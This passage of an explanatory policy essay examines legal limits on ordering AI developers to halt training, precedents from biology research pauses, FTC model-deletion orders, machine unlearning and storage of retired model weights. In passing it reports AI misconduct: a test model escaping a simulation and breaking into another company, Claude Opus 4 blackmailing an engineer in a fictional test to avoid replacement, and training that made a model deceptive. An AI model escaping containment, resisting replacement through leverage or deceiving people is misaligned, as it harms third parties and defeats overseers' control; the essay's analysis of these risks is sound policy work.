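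Neither government seems ready to make one. At the United Nations, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Alberto reports that Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In September, the two countries took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would help in an emergency but would not let either country check whether the other had stopped training.

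## How far does freedom to experiment limit a duty to stop?

A developer ordered to stop under any of these proposals could ask a court to strike down the order as a violation of its freedom. "Freedom to experiment" can mean that researchers have a right to inquire, that experiments produce knowledge everyone needs, or that firms have a liberty to do business, and each of these claims is grounds for objecting to a different kind of stop.

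The right to inquire covers thinking, arguing and publishing, so it is strongest against a ban on a research topic or a paper. It is much weaker against a pause in training, because a researcher can describe a training method without a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to carry it out. Some inquiry requires running an experiment, but scientists have never had a general right to endanger other people to test a hypothesis. US universities, for example, have to approve most federally funded experiments on human subjects before they begin.

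The value of knowledge is a public benefit, not a right, so anyone deciding on a halt can weigh it against the danger. It counts against deleting a model that researchers still need to study, and against a halt so broad that it stops safety work. Sometimes it favors a halt. OpenAI, for example, may well have learned more from two weeks of securing its research environments than it would have from two more weeks of training.

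A company could invoke its liberty to do business against any stop that costs it money, including a pause in training or a withdrawal, but this claim has little force in US courts. Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has upheld ordinary economic regulation whenever the legislature had a rational basis for it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, the most detailed study of how the Constitution would limit a halt, therefore expect little trouble from this claim. The government does owe a company fair procedure, whether or not it must also pay compensation. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that a law should define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, since the government cannot take such an interest away without a fair process.

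Scher works at MIRI, which wants an international halt, and MIRI describes the study as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. The study's conclusions are still fairly cautious.

### Which parts of a model are speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech from government restriction, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's answers count as speech. The best-known case concerns Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so he needed a license to publish his code. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed, but only about source code, which programmers write and read. The panel expressly left out object code, which only machines read. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons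 before* recounts how the court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never finished the rehearing because regulators had loosened the rules. The opinion is therefore not binding on any court, although it is the precedent people cite most often in this debate.

Mark and Scher apply the panel's distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. It probably does not protect weights, because no programmer writes them and they instruct a machine as object code does. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, reach the same conclusion about weights. It is hard to call weights expression if no human wrote them and no human can read them, and they point out that leading experts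 needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also oppose speech protection for weights, but the question is unsettled. The lawyer Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare in 2024 that language models have a claim to be "pure speech". Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech.

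Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is more contentious. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the user's speech, much as the law protects other tools that amplify a speaker, but not as the model's own. Listeners have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that restrictions raise a First Amendment problem when they affect human speakers or audiences. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) goes further and calls it "wacky" even to question whether words strung together are speech.

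Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that AI outputs are not protected speech. With Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, he argues that developers design a chatbot to be able to say almost anything, including things that neither its makers nor its users know or believe. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. This is a good argument against treating every answer as OpenAI's speech, but a weaker one against the listeners' claim, which doesn't depend on who is speaking.

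First Amendment protection is clearest for research papers. In the September 2025 version of their study, Mark and Scher wrote that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and "likely" protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. In the December 2025 version, they wrote that research publications are clearly protected. Their views on algorithms and weights did not change.

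### Forbidding a paper and forbidding a training run

US courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance. In 1971, the government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and the Court refused. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers have used that phrase as a test ever since.

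In 1979, a federal judge found the danger of publication great enough to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order did not keep the information secret, because a newspaper published similar material. The government then dropped the case, a few months after the order. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

That case matters for AI because some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. The Act makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Mark and Scher think courts would treat an AI version as a prior restraint and would want hard evidence of the danger. In 2025 they wrote that nobody had demonstrated AI's destructive power as governments had demonstrated the bomb's. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence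 than anything available then, but they show only what particular models did. A judge would still ask how suppressing a given paper would prevent immediate harm. Companies are free to keep their own methods secret, and a government that fears the spread of those methods may do better to ask them to do so.

Licensing is easier to defend. If models count as speech, requiring a license to release one is a milder kind of prior restraint, which courts allow with safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. That burden would be a problem for several proposals. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would instead require developers to win approval. During the first 45 days of a stop under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a free-speech claim would be one of the few a developer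 could bring.

The June 2026 export order had hardly any of these safeguards. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system, and objected that the public was not told what the threat was. Harvard Law Review noted that the export rules themselves exempt software already in wide circulation, partly out of respect for free access to information. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore escape the controls that apply to a more cautious rival.

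A judge would also ask why the government wanted to restrict a model. If the government objected to particular ideas, the restriction would have to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary. If the government was concerned with what the model does, regardless of the opinions it expresses, "intermediate scrutiny" would usually apply, which requires only an important interest and a rule that reasonably fits it. Mark and Scher illustrate the difference by contrasting a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons and the refusal of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They concede that the distinction can be unclear. Instructions for a weapon are still words, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to a safety test that looks for them.

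Even then, they think the government could win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, even though such training is plainly speech. The Court did not require proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. Courts may find that case a closer match for help with biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which is harder to prove.

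Salib and colleagues are more confident that a duty to stop can respect developers' rights. They see no violation if a developer has to shelve a model because it fails a safety test on designing biological weapons and the developer has no reliable way to prevent misuse. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which doesn't violate the rights of protesters who wanted to burn an effigy. They would object if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or set a standard they intended nobody to meet.

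Pausing training restricts speech least, because the model does not exist yet and nobody is reading its answers. A developer could reply that the government also may not severely restrict the tools of expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax censored nothing. But that tax singled out the press, and only a few large newspapers paid it. A limit on all training runs above a certain size, including those for models that design proteins, would be easier to defend.

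In March 2026, a federal judge found that California could probably require developers to publish summaries of their training data, because the summaries help customers choose between products. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of the decision. The judge's reasoning would give less support to requiring reports on internal models, which have no customers. In August, another judge ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. That case concerned federal contracts, but the same principle would apply to an order to stop development. An official with good evidence that a model is dangerous can still lose in court by saying publicly that the order is meant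 to punish the developer.

### Europe's two freedoms

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects research more directly than the US Constitution does. Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 16 recognizes the freedom to conduct a business, but only in accordance with EU and national law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways for the general interest.

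Article 52 allows a law to limit either freedom if the limit leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court checks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what the public gains. A recall would be hard to justify on the first test if anyone can already download the model, and it should fail the second if a new filter would make the model safe.

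In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it made human infections harder to treat. The court accepted that authorities may act without proof of harm, provided they have assessed the risk and it is more than conjecture. A halt to training after a documented break-in could probably meet that standard, but a permanent ban on a research field, based on theory alone, would be much harder to justify.

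The larger obstacle is the AI Act itself. As adopted in 2024, Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts work before release, and it matters more to companies because the work need not be scientific or noncommercial. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A test in which a model accidentally escapes a simulation and breaks into another company hardly fits that phrase, because the Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation.

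The exemption therefore protects a secret training run inside a large company as well as a doctoral student's experiment. The Charter does not require such a broad exemption. EU legislators could limit the exemption to small or academic projects, or withdraw it once a model passed some level of risk, as long as the new rule was proportionate.

### Two precedents from biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists asked only for caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and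 they did not ask for limits on the rest of molecular biology.

The pause was voluntary, and scientists appear to have respected it. It largely ended in February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH relaxed the rules over the following years.

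The second pause began on October 17, 2014, when the White House suspended new funding for some "gain-of-function" research after safety lapses at federal laboratories and a long dispute over experiments with bird flu. The suspension covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among mammals through the air. The policy exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have either effect, and agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

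Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said the pause halted 21 projects and that exceptions later allowed 10 of them to proceed. Some of the exempted work aimed to develop an animal in which researchers could test MERS treatments. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, and replaced it with case-by-case review before funding. Laboratories seem to have borne most of the loss, through delayed results and staff and animals left without experiments. The policy provided no compensation, although NIH could redirect money it had not yet paid out.

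Both cases resemble AI in that the danger was uncertain and much of the concern came from people in the field. An escaped virus can multiply and published weights can be copied, so a mistake with either may be impossible to undo. The 2014 pause initially covered work it was not meant to stop, and a rule against "dangerous AI research" would almost certainly do the same.

The most important difference is who paid for the work. US biologists relied heavily on public grants, and a government that declines to fund an experiment does not have to justify a ban, so neither pause tested how far a scientist's constitutional rights extend. Frontier AI developers raise their own money. To stop them, the government would have to forbid the work, without being able to offer a different grant in its place, and they could sue. The sums are also much larger, and developers have investors, leased data centers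 and several rivals planning product launches, which a biologist who waited seven months in 1974 did not.

Governments can also restrict research they do not fund. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It let the work resume early the next year, under extra rules, after a panel of residents had studied the question. The council acted to protect public health, and its rules applied regardless of who funded the research.

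The comparison is also weak on containment. The biologists at Asilomar could resume their experiments because scientists could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. An AI developer can disconnect a model from the internet, but a model that is good at finding security flaws may find one in the system that contains it. No one yet knows how to make a frontier model that is capable enough to be worth studying and reliably unable to escape.

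### Studying a dangerous model without making one

A total halt would stop some of the research that could lead to the halt being lifted, because researchers need a model with the fault to check whether a repair works. The export order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute in the middle of its tests, interrupting the sort of work that might have answered the government's question.

Researchers can often use a safer substitute for building a new frontier model. Mark and Scher describe an experiment in which training a language model to write insecure computer code made it more malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. The experimenters found this by making a small change to existing models. Such results help explain how training goes wrong, but some faults may appear only in more capable models. A weak model, for instance, may be unable to tell a test from real use, so studying it cannot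 reveal how a stronger model that can tell the difference would behave.

Keeping a dangerous model is usually easier to defend than building a new one. The money is already spent, the model's dangerous abilities already exist, and the main added risk is theft or misuse, which a government can reduce by limiting access. Training a more dangerous model to study it adds a new hazard, and the researcher should have to explain why no existing model would serve the same purpose.

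Developers may also be tempted to label their work "safety research." Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. Training with human feedback is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also turned language models into commercially successful chatbots. In Gan's simulations, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. An exemption for safety work therefore needs someone other than the developer to decide what qualifies, and Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't provide for one.

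| Way of drawing the line | What can continue | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for safety work | Tests, repairs and research on control | Keeps alive the work that could end the halt | Developers can relabel capability research |
| Supervised facilities | Dangerous experiments under outside control | Allows study of the actual model | Creates a target for thieves and gives the supervisor power over science |
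| Computing limit | Any experiment below a set size | Does not require judging a researcher's purpose | Misses dangerous small experiments and stops harmless large ones |
| Ban on named experiments | Everything not on the list | Interferes least with other research | The list goes out of date quickly |

Each of these is inadequate on its own, but they cover different gaps. A computing limit could leave universities and small companies alone, while a short list could identify the few small experiments that are too dangerous, such as letting a model rewrite and retrain itself without human review. A developer could then apply to study a halted model in a supervised facility. The exemption would cover a particular experiment rather than a company or department, so a firm could not protect an entire research program by calling it safety research. To prevent favoritism, the law could require supervisors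 to publish their reasons and let a judge review refusals.

### How much freedom?

Besides arguments about speech, supporters of wide freedom to experiment have practical ones. Nobody knows in advance which experiment will reveal a flaw, and an official who can forbid experiments can also protect a favored company or punish a critic. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open ones let many teams look for weaknesses. The signatories have a commercial interest in this claim, but it is true of much ordinary software.

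Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who would treat AI development as protected expression. Ball admits that this would limit the government's power, especially to regulate in detail how developers align their models. He calls the First Amendment "a wild leap of faith" and thinks the country should take it again. He still expects regulation to be possible, because he would aim it at AI companies as organizations rather than at their models.

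The best reply to an appeal to freedom to experiment is that the people put at risk have not consented. A mountaineer who takes a risk bears the consequences, but the employees of Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and if a much stronger model escaped, billions of people would be in the same position. Scientific freedom developed around experiments whose failures mostly stayed in the laboratory. Societies came to require permission for experiments that could harm other people, such as those involving human subjects or dangerous germs. Publishing a model does not solve this problem, since outsiders may find a flaw in it but nobody can take it back.

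Restrictions also harm people who did not consent, such as patients waiting for a treatment that a halt delays. A mistaken ban may also last for years because nobody can run the experiment that would prove it wrong. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban on researching a subject, but a much weaker one to halting a single training run for a few weeks while giving access to people trying to repair the fault.

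The US government can probably lawfully halt a large training run for good cause, but it probably cannot stop people from publishing better training methods. During a long halt, those methods would keep improving, and smaller runs would eventually produce the abilities that the halt was meant to prevent. The government would have to lower the limit on computing power to keep the same effect. Each reduction would restrict more universities and small laboratories, which have a much better claim to freedom of inquiry than OpenAI does.

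## What does retiring a model and its data involve?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on the day it received the export order of June 2026. Permanently deleting a dangerous model would take much longer, because the developer would also have to find every copy, identify which other models had learned from it, and convince outsiders that nothing was left. No government appears to have made a company do all of this because a model was dangerous. The best record of forced deletion comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which has made several companies delete models in privacy cases.

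### From the off switch to the last copy

The developer first cuts off access to the model. Closing its own app and paid interface is relatively easy, but cloud companies may also host the model, employees may use it in internal tools, and AI agents running on it may be partway through long tasks. An agent that stops abruptly can leave a database half updated, so someone has to check its unfinished work.

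Customers then have to move to another model. In a routine retirement, Anthropic recommends a replacement and asks customers to update their code as soon as possible. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a careful company retests everything it built on the old one. Versions that customers trained further for their own purposes also stop working. A developer that retires a model because it is dangerous may be unable to give notice, and it has to check that the replacement doesn't have the same fault, which a sibling model trained on the same practice tasks might well have.

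The search for copies covers more than the file used to serve customers. Developers also keep checkpoints (copies saved during training), compressed versions that need less computing power, experimental variants and backups. Outside testers may hold copies too. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and search their storage for matching files, but this finds only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. An inventory that the developer has kept since training began is more useful.

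An ordinary delete command often leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. Developers can avoid this problem by storing a model's weights only in encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, provided nobody saved an unencrypted copy.

The models that learned from the retired one remain. Developers often use one model to write training examples for the next, or to grade its answers, so someone has to follow the training records forward to find these models. Discarding the old model's bad outputs isn't enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues adjusted a model so that it favored owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. Asked for its favorite animal, the second model answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared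 when the two models had different base models. The risk of inheriting a hidden fault is therefore greatest within a developer's own family of models, where the records should also be best. Nobody can compile a full list of the models that customers and rivals have trained on the retired model's answers.

What to do with the training data depends on the fault. If the data included instructions for making a pathogen, the developer should remove them before training another model. If the tasks the model practiced on caused the fault, the developer should stop training on them but keep a copy, because researchers will need them to find out what went wrong.

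Investigators may also need the weights, the test results and the logs of what the model did, so deletion should come last. A company that destroys evidence during a lawsuit can face penalties, but keeping evidence can conflict with its duty to protect users' privacy. In May 2025, a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted for its users' privacy. The order stayed in force until September.

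Proving that no copy remains is the hardest step. A witness can watch an engineer destroy a file but cannot know whether another copy exists, and the supervised destruction in the Sanders–Casar bill would have the same weakness. Complete access logs, sworn statements from named employees and rewards for whistleblowers make a hidden copy riskier to keep, but they cannot show that there isn't one.

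None of these steps works once the weights are public. Each download is a complete model that runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. The developer can take down the official page and withdraw the license, but this stops only people who choose to comply. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies on people's own computers.

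### What the FTC made companies delete

The FTC's remedy, model disgorgement, makes a company give up something it gained by breaking the law. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a company that deletes only the data keeps much of the benefit, because the model was built from that data.

The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, required the firm to delete the data and anything derived from it, including "any algorithms or equations", and to name everyone with whom it had shared them. The order was mostly symbolic because, according to the Benton Institute, the firm had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint.

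Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" from its users' facial data. Everalbum could keep material that a court or agency needed as evidence, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and later swear that it had destroyed that material too. For ten years it had to create records showing that it had complied, and the FTC could demand copies and interview staff who agreed to talk. A regulator could apply most of these requirements to a dangerous model.

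In 2022, the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. WW had to destroy any models built from data collected without parents' consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes this as a sign that the FTC might routinely require companies to destroy models, even where models were not the real issue. The doorbell camera maker Ring and the education platform Edmodo also had to delete models, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2024).

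The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system often flagged innocent people. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete its images and the models derived from them, and to demand that outside firms that had received the images or models delete them and confirm the deletion in writing.

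In the latest example, the AI company Clarifai voluntarily deleted 3 million photos of OkCupid users and the face recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid, a dating site, had given Clarifai the photos in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without requiring any payment or deletion, and it had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had held the photos for nearly twelve years by the time it deleted them, so it may have given up very little.

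| Company | What it deleted or had to delete | How it showed compliance | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and everything derived from it | The order required a sworn statement, but the firm was bankrupt and unresponsive | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition models built with users' photos | Sworn statement within 90 days; records open to the FTC | None |
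| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data and any models built from it | Sworn statement within 90 days | $1.5 million, from the companies |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Customers' images and models derived from them | Sworn statement within 45 days; copies of its instructions to outside firms | None |
| Clarifai, 2026 | OkCupid photos and models trained on them | Certified to the FTC that the data was gone; told a member of Congress that the models were too | None |

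The companies paid for the deletion themselves, and only WW and Kurbo also paid a penalty. In every case the main proof of deletion was the company's own statement, usually under oath. That may be enough for a photo app, since executives have little reason to risk prison to keep an old face recognition model. A frontier model is worth far more, so the temptation to keep a copy would be greater.

### Would the same remedy suit a dangerous model?

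The FTC ordered deletion to stop companies from profiting by unlawful methods. After Everalbum deleted its models, it was free to build equally good ones from photos that people had agreed to share, and the FTC would have counted that as a success. If a government ordered a model deleted because it could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable replacement would defeat the order. The order would also have to limit building the next model. No FTC order does this, although Rite Aid's five-year ban on use comes close.

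Rite Aid's case is also the best precedent because the FTC objected mainly to what the system did to shoppers, rather than to how the company obtained its data. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices, which covers conduct likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. A lawyer could argue that selling access to a reckless AI agent meets this definition. The argument would be much weaker for a model the developer never released, because it has no customers to injure.

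The present FTC would probably not try. In 2024, the agency restricted Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later it set its own order aside, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation and the agency had not properly alleged a violation. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, had objected that unfairness "requires proof – not speculation – of harm", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. She had also warned against banning a useful product just because someone might misuse it, and most frontier models come close to fitting that description.

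The agency has also become less keen on deletion in privacy cases. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador saying people see such orders as "the more extreme measures", though he left all options open. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion.

No company has seriously contested the FTC's deletion remedy in court. Cambridge Analytica did not appear, and the other companies that received deletion orders agreed to them. A frontier developer would have much more to lose and would probably object to the words "in whole or in part". Developers combine data from a great many sources, so that wording could require them to delete a model because of one unlawful collection, even if the model would have been almost identical without it.

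### Pirated books destroyed, models kept

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors shows how a large developer can resolve a data dispute without losing a model. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. A judge ruled in June 2025 that training AI on books was fair use but acquiring pirated copies was not. The parties settled that summer, and a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, before legal fees.

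The Authors Guild explains that Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except those it is legally required to keep. Some objectors had asked the court to order the models deleted, but it overruled them and the models stayed in place, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval*.

Anthropic certified that it had not used either library of pirated books in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. News coverage nevertheless often describes the books as training material for Claude. If the certification is accurate, deleting Claude would have punished Anthropic without removing anything the model had learned from those files. The case therefore gives little indication of what a court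 would do with a commercial model built from stolen data.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) gives Anthropic no license for future training and leaves authors free to sue over what its models produce. Anthropic pays in installments, and the later ones come due sooner if the company raises at least $5 billion by selling preferred stock or at least $10 billion in a public offering. The total is more than it costs to train many leading models. A developer would still usually rather pay than retire its models, since they earn its money.

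### Why a model cannot simply forget

A developer that has to remove data would much rather erase what the model learned from it than destroy the model. Erasing it is difficult because a neural network doesn't keep its training examples in separate places. Each example shifts a huge number of weights very slightly, and each weight reflects millions of examples. The same fact may also appear in hundreds of documents, so removing one of them changes little.

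The sure way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it, which costs about as much as training the original. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods. In one, a developer divides its data into ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the developer later has to delete something, it needs to retrain only the model trained on that part. But the combined models perform worse than a single model trained on all the data, and the best-known chatbots do not work this way.

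A developer can sometimes retrain more cheaply from a checkpoint. If the bad material entered during post-training, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat only the later stages. OpenAI hoped to do something like this after it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

In machine unlearning, engineers adjust a finished model's weights, instead of retraining it, until it does badly on the unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues tried a method that scrambles a network's internal signals when a hazardous topic comes up. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, a small open model's score fell from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

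Most of the knowledge was still there, even though the unlearning had appeared to work. Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it by training the model further on ten unrelated examples. In a more demanding test, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the rest. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker might not need to train anything. With some unlearning methods, models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and compressing their weights to save memory raised this to 83%.

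Keeping the material out from the start works better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with nearly 7 billion weights, which added less than 1% to the computing required. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, though they could use dangerous information that a user typed in. That December, Igor Shilov and colleagues reported steering one subject into a particular set of weights during training so that they could remove those weights afterward. Restoring the subject took seven times as many training steps as it did after Li and colleagues' method. Both approaches require the developer to know before training what it will want to remove, and neither experiment used a frontier model.

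Unlearning is a reasonable extra precaution for a model whose weights stay private, since outsiders who can only query the model cannot retrain it. It is a poor substitute for deletion if someone might steal the weights. It also targets knowledge, but the faults behind the incidents of summer 2026 were habits, such as ignoring warning signs, which engineers cannot remove by deleting facts.

### Destroy the weights or lock them away?

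Storing an old model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The main cost is running the model for the public, and Haggstrom quotes Anthropic's explanation that this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

The same small size makes a stored model easy to carry away. RAND's warning that developers cannot yet protect weights from the most capable state hackers is the best argument for destroying them. But a retired model needs no internet connection, so its owner can keep it offline in a guarded building. The owner can also encrypt it and divide the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three, but no fewer, can open the file together. This is much safer than keeping the model on a network that thousands of employees use, though an insider could have copied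 the weights before they went into storage.

Destruction is permanent, and many alarms will be false, so a regulator that destroyed every model it stopped would destroy many safe ones. It would also destroy evidence that others may need. The eight states suing OpenAI may want their own experts to examine the models involved, and researchers need access to a model to repeat published findings about it.

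Anthropic promises to preserve the models it releases and those it deploys for significant internal use. When it retires a model, it will also write a report on how the model was used and interview the model about its development and deployment. The promise has no exception for dangerous models, though a court order to destroy one would presumably override it. It may not cover the models that matter most here, those halted during training, because the developer might never have put them to significant use. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it doesn't settle what would happen to the weights in a bankruptcy, when creditors might want to sell them to the highest bidder.

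Anthropic has another, more unusual reason to preserve retired models. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists risks to "the welfare of the models themselves" among the possible costs of retirement. Nobody knows whether a language model has any welfare to protect. If there is a reasonable chance that it does, keeping a 2-terabyte file is an inexpensive precaution that lets people decide later, when they know more. Model welfare can't count for much against a serious risk to human lives, but sealed storage usually avoids the need to choose between the two.

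There is also a safety reason to preserve retired models, which does not depend on their welfare. In a 2025 test that used a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A model that expects its owner to preserve it may have less reason to resist a shutdown, though there is little evidence that promises of preservation change how models behave.

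Sealed storage looks like the better default for a model with faulty behavior, because destroying the model would deprive researchers of the best specimen of the fault, and a thief would gain only an unreliable model. The case for destruction is strongest when the model has an ability that a thief could use at once, such as giving reliable help with a biological weapon, and no public model can match it. Even then, investigators should finish their work first. A regulator could also order storage for two or three years and then decide again, since newer models will have overtaken the old one and it might no longer be worth stealing.

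### What users lose

Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't help the people who used it every day. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that they had lost a writing partner or a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose the model on a given day, but because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was several hundred thousand people.

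People who talked to GPT-4o every evening can't measure its loss in hours of retesting, as software customers can, and a newer model with better test scores may not console them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's promise for going beyond anything he has seen from other developers, but says the next task is to find practical ways to keep some access to old models.

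A developer may have to prevent continued access to a dangerous model. This can be awkward when users are attached to the model, as some were to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and families later sued the company, claiming that the model's agreeable replies had deepened their relatives' mental crises. Some users mourned the same warmth that others blamed, in part, for the harm. Abruptly removing such a model could also hurt people who depend on it, so the developer would need to tell them plainly why it was being retired and where they could find human help.

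## What does stopping cost, and who loses if nothing is arranged?

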